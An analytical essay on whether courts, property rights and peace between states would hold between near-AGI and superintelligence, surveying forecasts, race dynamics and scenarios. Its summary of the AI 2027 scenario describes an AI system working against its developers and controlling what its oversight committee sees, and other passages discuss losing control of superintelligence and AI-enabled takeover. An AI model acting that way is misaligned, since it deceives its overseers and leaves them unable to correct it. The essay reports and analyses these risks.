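# Will society stay orderly between near-AGI and superintelligence?

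## What is being assumed, and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Many people who plan for a world with superintelligence, whether they are buying shares or drafting laws, assume that in the months or years before it exists, courts will keep enforcing contracts, owners will keep their property and the major states will stay at peace. This is the assumption of continued order, and the people who rely on it seldom state it.

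Take someone who bought shares in Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, when they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. She need not be rich or well connected. According to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for retail investors. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, put the company's value after the first trades at around $2 trillion. Suppose she expects AI to do most paid work before she retires, and means to sell the shares after superintelligence arrives and live on the proceeds. Anthropic then has to do well against its rivals, which is the ordinary business risk. Several other things have to hold as well:

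- No war between great powers destroys the data centres, the chip factories or the stock exchange.
- No government, faction or insider seizes the company, or takes its models and leaves the shareholders with the shell.
- Courts still enforce a shareholder's claim, even against a company far more powerful than any that exists now.
- Somebody will still buy the shares, and will pay in a currency that buys something. She depends on a sale because, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out, the company plans no dividends.

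If any one of these fails, she can be right about AI and right about Anthropic and still end up with nothing.

Her share gives her a claim on Anthropic's value but no real say in what the company does. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains. The prospectus does warn her about the technology. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* highlights "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the chance that new models will arrive too fast for the company to evaluate them. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the prospectus plays down the danger, and that Anthropic wants to sound as much like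 a normal company as it can. The shareholder's plan depends on Anthropic remaining a normal company.

### The stages and the race between them

Near-AGI is AI that does much, though not all, of the work of skilled professionals, including AI researchers. Researchers matter more here than other professionals because their work produces better AI. The interval is the time between near-AGI and superintelligence, and nobody knows how long it would last. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) cites surveys in which machine-learning researchers thought it likely (75%) that superintelligence would follow human-level machine intelligence within thirty years. That estimate is consistent with an interval of eight months or of decades, which would give society very different amounts of time to adapt.

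An intelligence explosion would make the interval short. The term means rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. A better system finds improvements faster, those improvements yield a still better system, and so on until something slows the loop down. Bostrom and colleagues trace the idea to a 1965 paper by I. J. Good. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to close this loop, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The process is meant to make the shareholder rich, but it would also give courts, regulators and foreign governments less time to adjust, and she needs all of them to keep working.

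A final sprint is a last, much faster stretch of development in which the leading developer tries to reach superintelligence before anyone can respond. Unlike an intelligence explosion, a sprint is something people decide on. A developer might, for example, stop selling its best model and use all its computers for AI research. An intelligence explosion could happen while several developers are equally advanced and none is sprinting, and a sprint could stall because the research turned out to be hard.

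A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals if it chooses. A sprinter might hope to gain this advantage, and its rivals would fear it. The notion was implicit in earlier writing on AI, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined it explicitly in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the holder is an AI and the advantage must be enough to take over the whole world. Writers now apply the term to companies and states too. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, adds two cautions. The advantage is relative to the opposition, so a weapon able to conquer the world of the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination may also be a much higher bar than destruction, since nuclear powers can already ruin one another, but none can do so and be safe from retaliation. The concept matters for the interval even if nobody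 ever gains such an advantage, because a state that expects a rival to gain one has a reason to act early.

### What counts as order

"Order" covers at least three things that can fail separately. The first is domestic law and politics, where governments hold elections and obey their courts, and companies obey the law. The second is property, where owners keep what is theirs and contracts bind the people who signed them. The third is peace between the major states.

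The United States held a presidential election in 1944, in the middle of a world war, so domestic politics can continue after peace ends. During the same war it interned Japanese Americans, many of whom lost their farms and shops, which shows that order can fail for some people while it holds for most. A legislature could nationalise every AI company by an ordinary statute, in peacetime, and pay the shareholders whatever it thought fair. That would be expropriation, which means a state or another power taking property from its owner, with or without payment, but the rule of law would survive. A government might also ignore its courts on every political question and still leave investors alone because it wanted their money. An argument that one part of order will hold therefore doesn't show that the other two will. Trouble in one part can still spread to the others, as when a war gives governments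 emergency powers that are soon used on property.

Any of these parts could turn out in three ways. Order may hold. It may break visibly, in a missile strike, a cancelled election or a decree that closes the stock exchange. Or it may survive only in form, so that parliament still votes, judges still sit and the share register still lists the owner's name, but a developer, a handful of officials, or AI systems that no one effectively supervises make all the important decisions. Our shareholder might then receive correct quarterly statements for years and learn whether her rights would be honored only when she tried to use them.

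Hollow order is hard to spot from outside because most of the usual signs of order are still there. A fair test is whether an institution can still make a powerful party act against its wishes. Anthropic's voting rules give public shareholders little power, but this isn't hollow order, because the rules do so openly and by contract, and a court could enforce them.

### Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on the transition

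The paper by Bostrom and colleagues is an early attempt to work out how a transition to superintelligence would affect institutions. They assume, without arguing for it, that superintelligence is coming, and ask what follows for policy. To avoid picking a political philosophy, they try using what they call a vector field. Whatever weight a reader now gives to a goal such as economic equality, they ask whether the special circumstances of the transition should raise or lower that weight.

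One circumstance is turbulence, in which existing agreements might weaken and long-range planning might become harder. At home, legislators might rush through bad rules, or pass good ones that soon become outdated. The authors expect worse problems between states, where institutions are weaker and a considered policy typically takes years or decades to devise and carry out. A treaty process that takes ten years would finish too late if the interval between near-AGI and superintelligence lasted only two.

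Another is what they call reshuffling, which comes in two kinds. In concentration, income or influence becomes more unequal, until in the extreme case one person or organisation controls everything. In permutation, people change places, so that present wealth is a poor predictor of future wealth. They give several mechanisms. Capital income is less evenly spread than wages, so AI that replaces labour widens the gap. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Rapid technical change makes some bets hugely profitable and wipes out others. Automated security could let a regime survive without the support of the public or the wider elite, which removes an old check on what rulers can take.

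Bostrom and colleagues claim only that concentration and permutation are more likely to reach extremes than in normal times, not that either is likely. This is a reason to examine the assumption of continued order, but it is much weaker than a forecast that the assumption will fail.

Investors normally protect themselves against a reshuffle by diversifying, but a footnote in the paper gives several reasons why this may not be enough. Some of the assets that matter, such as secretive start-ups, are not for sale to most people. Prices may move too fast for anyone to rebalance in time. Even a perfectly diversified investor can fall behind a newcomer who gambles everything and wins. The paper adds that hedging is especially hard where contracts and property rights are violated on a large scale. This seems to me the most serious problem for our shareholder. Owning forty companies instead of one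 protects her against choosing the wrong company, but hardly at all against courts that no longer enforce shareholders' claims, because all forty claims fail together.

The paper also discusses consent, where it comes close to describing order that survives only in form. Suppose someone builds a "super-persuader", a system that can talk almost any unaided person into almost any deal. People would still sign contracts, but their signatures would no longer show that they had freely agreed. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that consent might count only if the person had their own qualified AI adviser.

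To deal with the speed of AI progress, the paper proposes that governments either become able to change constitutions and impose global arrangements far faster than treaties allow, or slow AI down until ordinary procedure can keep up. The first option is awkward because a government that can rewrite its constitution in a month can also remove the parts that restrain it. The paper even allows that it could be better to let some actor gain a decisive strategic advantage, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophic failure of coordination. On that view, keeping the world stable may conflict with keeping its present political order.

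### Where people make the assumption

Economic models usually take it as a premise that society will stay orderly. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all economically valuable work. In the long run, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero, so almost all income goes to owners of something other than labour. A reader who concludes that she should buy computing power now is also assuming that today's owners will still be the owners then. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* criticises economists for taking property rights as given. In a draft titled *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that he had worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can.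 Once he did ask, he concluded that things "would go bananas".

Savings advice relies more heavily on the assumption. In the discussion under *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, one commenter plans to buy "AGI stock" as a hedge against losing work to automation. Of Dollars And Data's *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World* suggests that a reader who expects AI to replace everyone might as well own the robots, but warns that the strategy could prove disastrous if AGI never comes or costs too much to run. Those risks concern the technology forecast. *Keeping capital is the challenge* raises the risk that legal protection could fail, since public investing has worked partly because the law steps in when someone steals a person's shares or denies her a vote.

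The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* disputes the common claim that money will stop mattering. Its main concern is that AI that replaces labour would weaken society's incentive to care about people and entrench those who already hold power. Commenters disagree about what an individual should do. One calls saving money to spend after AGI a bad strategy, and another thinks the big question is whether property rights remain stable. Even advice not to save depends on some kind of order. Elon Musk has called retirement saving irrelevant (Fortune, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*), but a person without savings in a world of plenty still needs somebody to share with her.

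Most governance plans assume there will be time to carry them out. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the whole industry to slow down, and Moran quotes his hope that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety work. Rivals would have to keep to the slower pace throughout, and Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down alone. That same month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist and create a Cabinet-level agency. For the ban to work, Congress has to pass the bill, officials have to staff the agency and write the rules, and developers have to obey them, all before anyone builds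 a superintelligent system.

Order between states has an even weaker basis. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

A pause, if it worked, would lengthen the interval between near-AGI and superintelligence, giving the other plans some of the time they need. But society would still have to be orderly enough at the start for a government to impose it.

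### Three positions

People disagree in late 2026 over whether near-AGI is already here, and so over whether the interval has begun. The best-known statements on each side are about superintelligence, so they bear on this question only indirectly. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay titled "Superintelligence is Arriving" on November 22, VOA reports. He thinks forthcoming models could automate AI research, which would place the world at near-AGI or just short of it. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein replied that "There is no risk superintelligence is coming" and that the danger lies in the people who control the software, according to Common Dreams. She did not address near-AGI by name, but anyone who shares her view has little reason to think the interval has begun.

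Among people who take the interval seriously, some expect ordinary life and institutions to continue through it, though under strain. Others expect a final sprint to end the calm, because rivals who see it coming will react and a leader close to winning may not feel bound by the rules. A third group expects courts, parliaments and share registers to survive in form while control passes to whoever runs the most capable AI, or to the AI itself.

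People who disagree about whether society would stay orderly disagree first about how long the interval would last and who could see what is happening inside the leading developers. They also disagree about whether a rival state would attack rather than wait, and whether deterrence or an agreement could stop it. Other disputes are about whether governments and developers would obey the law when they could gain so much by breaking it, whether owners would keep their property, and whether the public would stay calm. The answers depend on one another. For example, a rival state has to notice a rush to superintelligence before it can attack to stop it, and courts can protect shareholders only if the interval is long enough for them to hear the case.

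## The view that ordinary life and institutions will carry on

Most people who expect society to stay orderly between near-AGI and superintelligence think it will absorb powerful AI slowly enough, or in small enough steps, for courts, firms and governments to adjust. They seldom claim that AI will stay weak. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades. They consider this the median outcome, and also recommend that people keep treating AI as a tool under human control.

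### Why adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from laboratory to society into four stages. Invention produces new AI methods, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider growth in its use, which may require changes to organisations, customs and laws. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan uses software as an example. Language models are the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Early adopters use it to make simple apps, and much later people might come to expect software fitted to each user. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a jump in invention doesn't speed up the others.

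Safety concerns are one limit on how quickly institutions adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own validation, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during validation the model was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

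Another limit is how quickly organisations can change. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI repeating the pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That figure is old now, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

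The third limit is that AI often has to learn from the world. In a few hours of playing against itself, AlphaZero learned to beat any human at chess. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took over two decades because the early versions weren't safe to release on the roads. Much of the knowledge in a firm is also unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it one workplace at a time.

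Slow change would help keep society orderly by giving institutions time to adapt. Job losses would be gradual, and regulators could deal with each use of AI as it appeared. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People decide what an AI system is allowed to do, and they can limit it with audits, access controls and automatic shut-offs. Careless companies also tend to lose to their competitors. Cruise, a self-driving company, fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo after regulators revoked its licence. On this view, the courts would have decades to work out what the Anthropic shareholder's rights mean.

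### Research inside the laboratory

A hospital's caution in adopting AI does not slow a company that uses its own model to build the next one. The company needs no outside customers for that work, and it can often check code and experiments quickly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, which Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, identifies the main disagreement as whether progress depends on feedback from real use, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, or whether a laboratory can develop superintelligence in relative isolation. Laboratories seem able to train models to code without much outside feedback, and a model that became superhuman at coding might carry some of that ability into other fields.

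Since then the prospect of automated research has moved closer. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a February 2026 essay published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional and on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, predicts that within a year or two each leading American laboratory will have an effective workforce of hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that he now expects AI research to be automated from end to end and is "not sure society is ready". Both statements are forecasts, and Jack Clark, as a co-founder of Anthropic, has an interest in people believing his. Still, they concern AI laboratories, where the usual obstacles to adoption are weakest.

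Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated the objection. Their essay grants that self-improving AI might speed up progress in AI methods without limit, though they thought a gradual increase in automation more likely. They replied at greater length in September 2025 in their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, and that a laboratory can't remove the obstacles to deployment by improving a model's design. They also said then that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion. A footnote concedes that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens, and elsewhere they add that if they are wrong, their whole view probably is.

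Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a runaway research programme may find little. They think people working with AI are already near the limit of what anyone can do at many important tasks, because the outcomes are partly random. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams at forecasting elections, or than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, the "super-persuader" that worried Bostrom and colleagues can't exist. Second Thoughts answers that AI with only human-level judgment could still matter a great deal if a company ran millions of copies at high speed.

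The reply about deployment is good economics, but it is a weaker reason to expect order. A developer can use a system internally, and a government can use one for hacking or weapons design, without waiting for hospitals and insurers to adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build nuclear power stations. The comparison is fair for civilian AI, but the weapons are what matter for peace between states. A rival government may also act on what it expects a laboratory to achieve, long before any effect appears in productivity figures.

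Slow adoption of a technology does not guarantee social order. Factories took forty years to learn to use electricity, from the 1880s to the early 1920s. That period included the First World War and the Russian Revolution, after which the new Russian government seized private firms without compensation. Electricity caused neither event, but its slow spread did not protect Russian shareholders from losing their property. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and concentrated power among the dangers of normal AI, and recall that the Industrial Revolution brought harsh working conditions and upheaval.

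*AI as Normal Technology* covers only the early part of the interval. It describes a world with far more advanced AI than today's, does not try to look past it, and considers the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. The EA Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting gradual progress over a few decades to something very like AGI, able to replace people in much of what they do. If that reading is right, he expects a long interval and a strange world by the end of it, and "normal" is a poor name for the view.

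### Altman's gentle singularity

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects much faster change than this but still thinks people will cope. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) writes that "the takeoff has started" and calls the current use of AI to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He considers what would follow if AI did a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, and he expects whole classes of jobs to disappear. He thinks living through all this will probably "feel impressive but manageable".

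Altman's main reason is that people get used to each advance. They were amazed that a machine could write a good paragraph, and soon they were asking when it would write a novel. Progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but each step is small enough for people to adjust. Altman asks readers to imagine how a description of AI in 2025 would have sounded in 2020. He also expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before, which would let a new social contract arrive gradually. He expects people to still love their families and "swim in lakes" through the 2030s.

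Ordinary life may well carry on, but it can do so even under a government that has stopped obeying its courts. Altman's evidence is mostly about how individuals get used to new products, and institutions adjust more slowly. If AI did a decade's worth of research at the old pace every month, it would do 240 years' worth in the time it took to pass a bill that needed two years. The years from 2020 to 2025 also didn't test how a government behaves when it believes a rival is about to overtake it permanently.

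Altman attaches conditions, too. He says the best path starts with solving the alignment problem, which means guaranteeing that AI systems act on what people really want over the long term. The next step is making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Someone who doubts that developers will manage either step has no reason to share his confidence about the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, complains that Altman is reassuring readers when the default outcome is clearly not fine. Even the sympathetic newsletter Faster, Please! warns in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* that he is "hardly a disinterested observer".

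The law might survive partly because it is useful to AI systems. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to sign contracts and go to court much as companies do. He also expects them to write, interpret and enforce law, which he thinks will transform the legal order.

Altman means his claim to cover the whole period from near-AGI to superintelligence, and he ends by hoping that humanity will pass "uneventfully through superintelligence". He offers little evidence about the later part of that period, beyond the fact that progress has been smooth so far.

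### Why the curve might be smooth

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) gives a better argument for a smooth transition. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so he reasons that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI. That version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as AGI would bring. Whoever then builds AGI will have rivals with systems nearly as good, in an economy that has already changed. A single project would therefore find it hard to go from obscurity to a decisive strategic advantage.

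Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year; at 3% a year, it takes about 23 years. "Slow" is therefore misleading, and one heading in his essay reads "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He argues that weaker systems will have large effects earlier, so the world will change sooner than it would if those effects depended on one breakthrough.

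According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, who modelled this kind of takeoff, predicted about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it.

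Spreading the growth over many firms also doesn't spread it over many countries. Suppose two economies start at equal size, and one doubles in four years while the other keeps growing at 3%. The second ends up at about 56% of the size of the first. If military capability grows along with output, as Christiano expects, the second country has cause for alarm well before superintelligence exists, even if a hundred competing companies produced the gap. On his view, a single developer is less likely to take the world by surprise, but states have reason to fear each other sooner.

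Christiano's view also conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's. He expects weaker systems to transform the economy before stronger ones arrive, while they think the economy takes decades to absorb new technology. If they are right about the economy but wrong about research, ordinary businesses would look much as they do now when a laboratory built a far stronger system, and the early warning Christiano counts on would never come. World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so by his measure the takeoff hasn't started.

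Christiano's argument depends on adoption speeding up. Second Thoughts suggests how this could happen. AI could adapt itself to existing jobs, so that firms wouldn't have to reorganise around it, and start-ups or lightly regulated countries could outcompete everyone who held back. Faster adoption would support Christiano's argument but undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's, so nobody can rely on both for reassurance. Christiano's argument covers the whole period up to superintelligence, but it only predicts how close the competitors will be, and close competitors may still fight.

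### Most wars are limited

Critics of the push for AI dominance doubt that one state's lead in AI would be decisive, because states fight most wars for limited aims with a fraction of their resources. The United States has an economy nearly 1,200 times as large as Afghanistan's, and its forces had better equipment in every domain. Yet it spent about $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan and withdrew in 2021, and the Taliban returned to power. It could probably have won by fighting without restraint, but it was unwilling to accept the political consequences and loss of life. Political will, cost and voters' patience often decide such wars, and better AI changes those only indirectly. By this argument, a rival can tolerate an American lead in AI, just as it has tolerated American leads in aircraft and satellites.

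The critics concede that technology would be critical in a total war, where a state commits everything it has. That is a large concession, because a government that expects a rival to gain permanent power over it would see the stakes very differently than the United States did in Afghanistan, and would find the same technological lead much more dangerous. The United States could withdraw because losing there didn't threaten its survival. Afghanistan also shows how hard it is to govern a hostile population, but a state with superintelligence might only want to disable another's nuclear weapons, which requires no occupation.

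The critics answer that nobody should build a national strategy around such an unlikely war. Preparing for it would signal aggressive intent and could help cause it. This advice is sensible, and governments might follow it, but it depends on leaders choosing restraint. The years of the American nuclear monopoly are more direct evidence of whether they would. The limited-war argument is strongest early in the interval, when near-AGI improves planning and logistics and disputes between states are still familiar. The critics make the claim only for the next few decades, and an intelligence explosion could bring decades of change within months.

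### Leaders who don't believe it

Order might also hold because the people able to break it don't believe superintelligence is coming. A president who thinks it is marketing has no reason to bomb a data centre or seize a company over it. This disbelief could persist even after a good deal of progress. Hyperdimensional describes a scenario in which automated research speeds up AI dramatically while most of the public and most policymakers barely notice, and pundits complain that the promised revolution has produced more of the same. Markets and diplomacy would then continue much as usual.

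Narayanan and Kapoor give such a leader respectable grounds for disbelief. In their AI as Normal Technology newsletter, they predicted that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, attributes their popularity mainly to people wanting them to be right. That is a reason to expect the disbelief to last, though it doesn't make them wrong.

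But disbelief in superintelligence can keep the peace only if no government able to attack is even moderately worried. A leader who sees a one in ten chance of permanent subordination may think that is enough to act on. The bill in Congress to ban superintelligence and the reported agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI suggest that disbelief was already not universal by late 2026. The heads of the leading developers do believe in superintelligence, and disbelief elsewhere leaves them freer to attempt a final sprint because few outsiders would be trying to stop them.

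Disbelief can also end abruptly. A government might change its mind after a single briefing, when a rival's laboratory appears to be weeks from superintelligence. By then, threats and sabotage may be the only measures quick enough to make a difference, whereas two years earlier the government could have proposed inspections, passed laws and talked to its rivals.

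## The view that a fast final sprint will break the calm

The view that a sprint will break the calm starts with leaders who have stopped doubting. Its supporters think that once governments take superintelligence seriously they will stop behaving normally, and that this will happen while superintelligence is still only a prospect. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence would give whoever has it first a decisive strategic advantage.
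2. Several governments or developers come to believe this.
3. They also believe that the last stretch of development will be short.
4. Each expects to do better by acting before the stretch ends than by waiting. The leader can sprint, and those behind can steal its models, sabotage its data centres or attack.
5. So restraint fails before superintelligence exists.

A government that wrongly expects a rival to gain permanent power next spring has the same reason to attack this winter as a government that is right. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons that turned out not to exist. Evidence that superintelligence is far off therefore helps only if the governments that could start a war accept it. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the technology, and a war over it could still break out.

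The argument is mainly about peace between states. But a government that thinks it is months away from winning or losing everything also has reasons to seize companies, silence their employees and ignore its courts.

### Why a race might defeat itself

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI before China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. For the sake of argument, it accepts two assumptions that the case for racing needs, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and above all concerned to survive. To be decisive, the advantage would have to defeat nuclear retaliation and come suddenly, because rivals could keep pace with a gradual improvement or interrupt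 it.

From these assumptions they derive three dangers, beginning with war. A nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might hit data centres or chip factories before the project finished. It could use hackers or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small, and having these milder options makes an attack more tempting. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this:

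- Its rivals haven't noticed that superintelligence matters. But then there is nobody to race against.
- It hides the project. They think this unlikely to work, given the electricity, construction, supply chains and researchers involved.
- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. That requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears, but keeping the research secret gives China more reason to attack.

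The next danger is losing control of the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but argue that the risk is greater if the assumptions behind racing are true. A system able to overpower every army would be a mortal threat to its builders if it stopped obeying them. Only very fast progress could give one state that large a military lead, and such progress would leave little time to work out how to control the system.

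Finally, winning the race could destroy the democracy the winner set out to defend. Whoever controlled an AI system able to defeat China could also defeat everyone else in the United States. A coup would become far easier, and democracy would depend on the goodwill of a handful of people.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their example, read in the way that fits their text, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state that held back gets 0. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. With these payoffs, holding back is better whenever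 *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%.

The numbers are only illustrative, though, and the result depends heavily on the lone racer's payoff of 2. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman set this figure low because the winner risks war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. But they treat the state as a single decision-maker. A president or chief executive who expected to hold power afterwards might not count the end of democracy as a loss.

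They also describe a case where restraint fails without anyone being greedy. In this case, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds off, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers equally bad. It goes ahead, knowing that it is risking human extinction. If an agreement could bring the 20% down to 5%, it would stop.

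Acting early is better only for a state that expects others to act early. This leaves a gap in the argument that a sprint is inevitable, but it doesn't make restraint likely, because two states that both prefer peace can still race if neither trusts the other.

### How two scenarios play out

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a sprint month by month, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, and builds a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. The story splits in October 2027, a month after OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them. The table follows the version in which OpenBrain keeps racing.

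| Date | Law and government in the US | Companies | Relations with China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | No major change | China starts to nationalise its AI research around DeepCent | Chinese intelligence plans to steal OpenBrain's best model |
| January–February 2027 | The President decides against nationalising OpenBrain and adds security rules to its military contract | OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research | China steals Agent-2; the US retaliates with cyberattacks; both move forces around Taiwan |
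| March–June 2027 | OpenBrain's staff need security clearances | AI takes over coding; OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and people worried about safety | One spy still passes research secrets to Beijing |
| July 2027 | Rival firms ask for rules to slow OpenBrain, but it has the President's support | OpenBrain announces AGI and releases a cheap version | China keeps working from the stolen model |
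| August 2027 | Officials wiretap OpenBrain's employees and plan how to give it other firms' data centres | The stock market booms | The Pentagon plans strikes on Chinese data centres; China's approaches about arms control lead nowhere |
| October 2027 | Congress issues subpoenas; officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain | A whistleblower leaks the warning about Agent-4 | China joins other countries in demanding a pause |
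| November–December 2027 | Senior officials come to rely on Agent-5 for advice | OpenBrain reaches superintelligence | China offers large concessions for a treaty, and the President refuses |

In the scenario, nine months pass between AI taking over coding and superintelligence. Its authors think progress could plausibly be about five times faster or slower, so this period might last less than two months or almost four years.

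The story by Kokotajlo and colleagues contains theft, sabotage and threatening troop movements, but no war before superintelligence arrives. Relations between states worsen, while domestic institutions keep working, at least in form. Newspapers publish leaks, Congress investigates, and the White House drops a plan to replace OpenBrain's chief executive after employees protest. The committee that is supposed to supervise OpenBrain votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and Agent-5 later manages what the committee sees. The story is therefore at least as much about people losing control of AI while institutions still function as it is about panic.

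OpenBrain's shareholders grow very rich on paper. Owners of the trailing companies are worse off, because the government has a plan to take their data centres under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets a president direct private industry. In the other ending, which is better for humanity, the US does centralise computing power, according to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025). The Anthropic shareholder's outcome would depend on whether her company was OpenBrain or one of the others.

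Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a similarly short period between AGI and superintelligence, possibly less than a year. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects AI to be able to do AI research by the end of 2027. In a slower version, the first rough automated researchers appear in 2026 or 2027, progress is ten times faster by 2028, and superintelligence follows by the end of the decade. He expects a decisive military advantage from superintelligence and "one of the most intense and volatile moments of human history".

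Katzke and Futerman count Aschenbrenner among those who want a coalition of democracies to win the race, and quote his hope that America can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers". His plan depends on the Constitution holding during the months he calls volatile, and on China accepting defeat. One critic, who wants an international ban on superintelligence, thinks hawkish writers like Aschenbrenner stop reasoning too early. They predict espionage and sabotage, but the critic sees no reason for China to stop at those if defeat would end its independence.

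### What has come true so far

*AI 2027* depicts AGI arriving in 2027. Its forecasters later explained that this was their single most likely year and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. In July 2025 they pushed back their median date for AI that can take over all coding by a year and a half, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast that in 2025 annual spending on data centres would reach $400 billion and the leading company would be worth $1 trillion. The big technology companies spent several hundred billion dollars that year, so the first forecast was about right. The second was too high, since investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion in October.

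Some evidence supports Aschenbrenner's idea of a rough automated researcher. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* cites Amodei's statement in September 2025 that Claude was writing the "vast majority" of the code for new Claude models. But writing code is only part of research, and Amodei was describing his own company's product.

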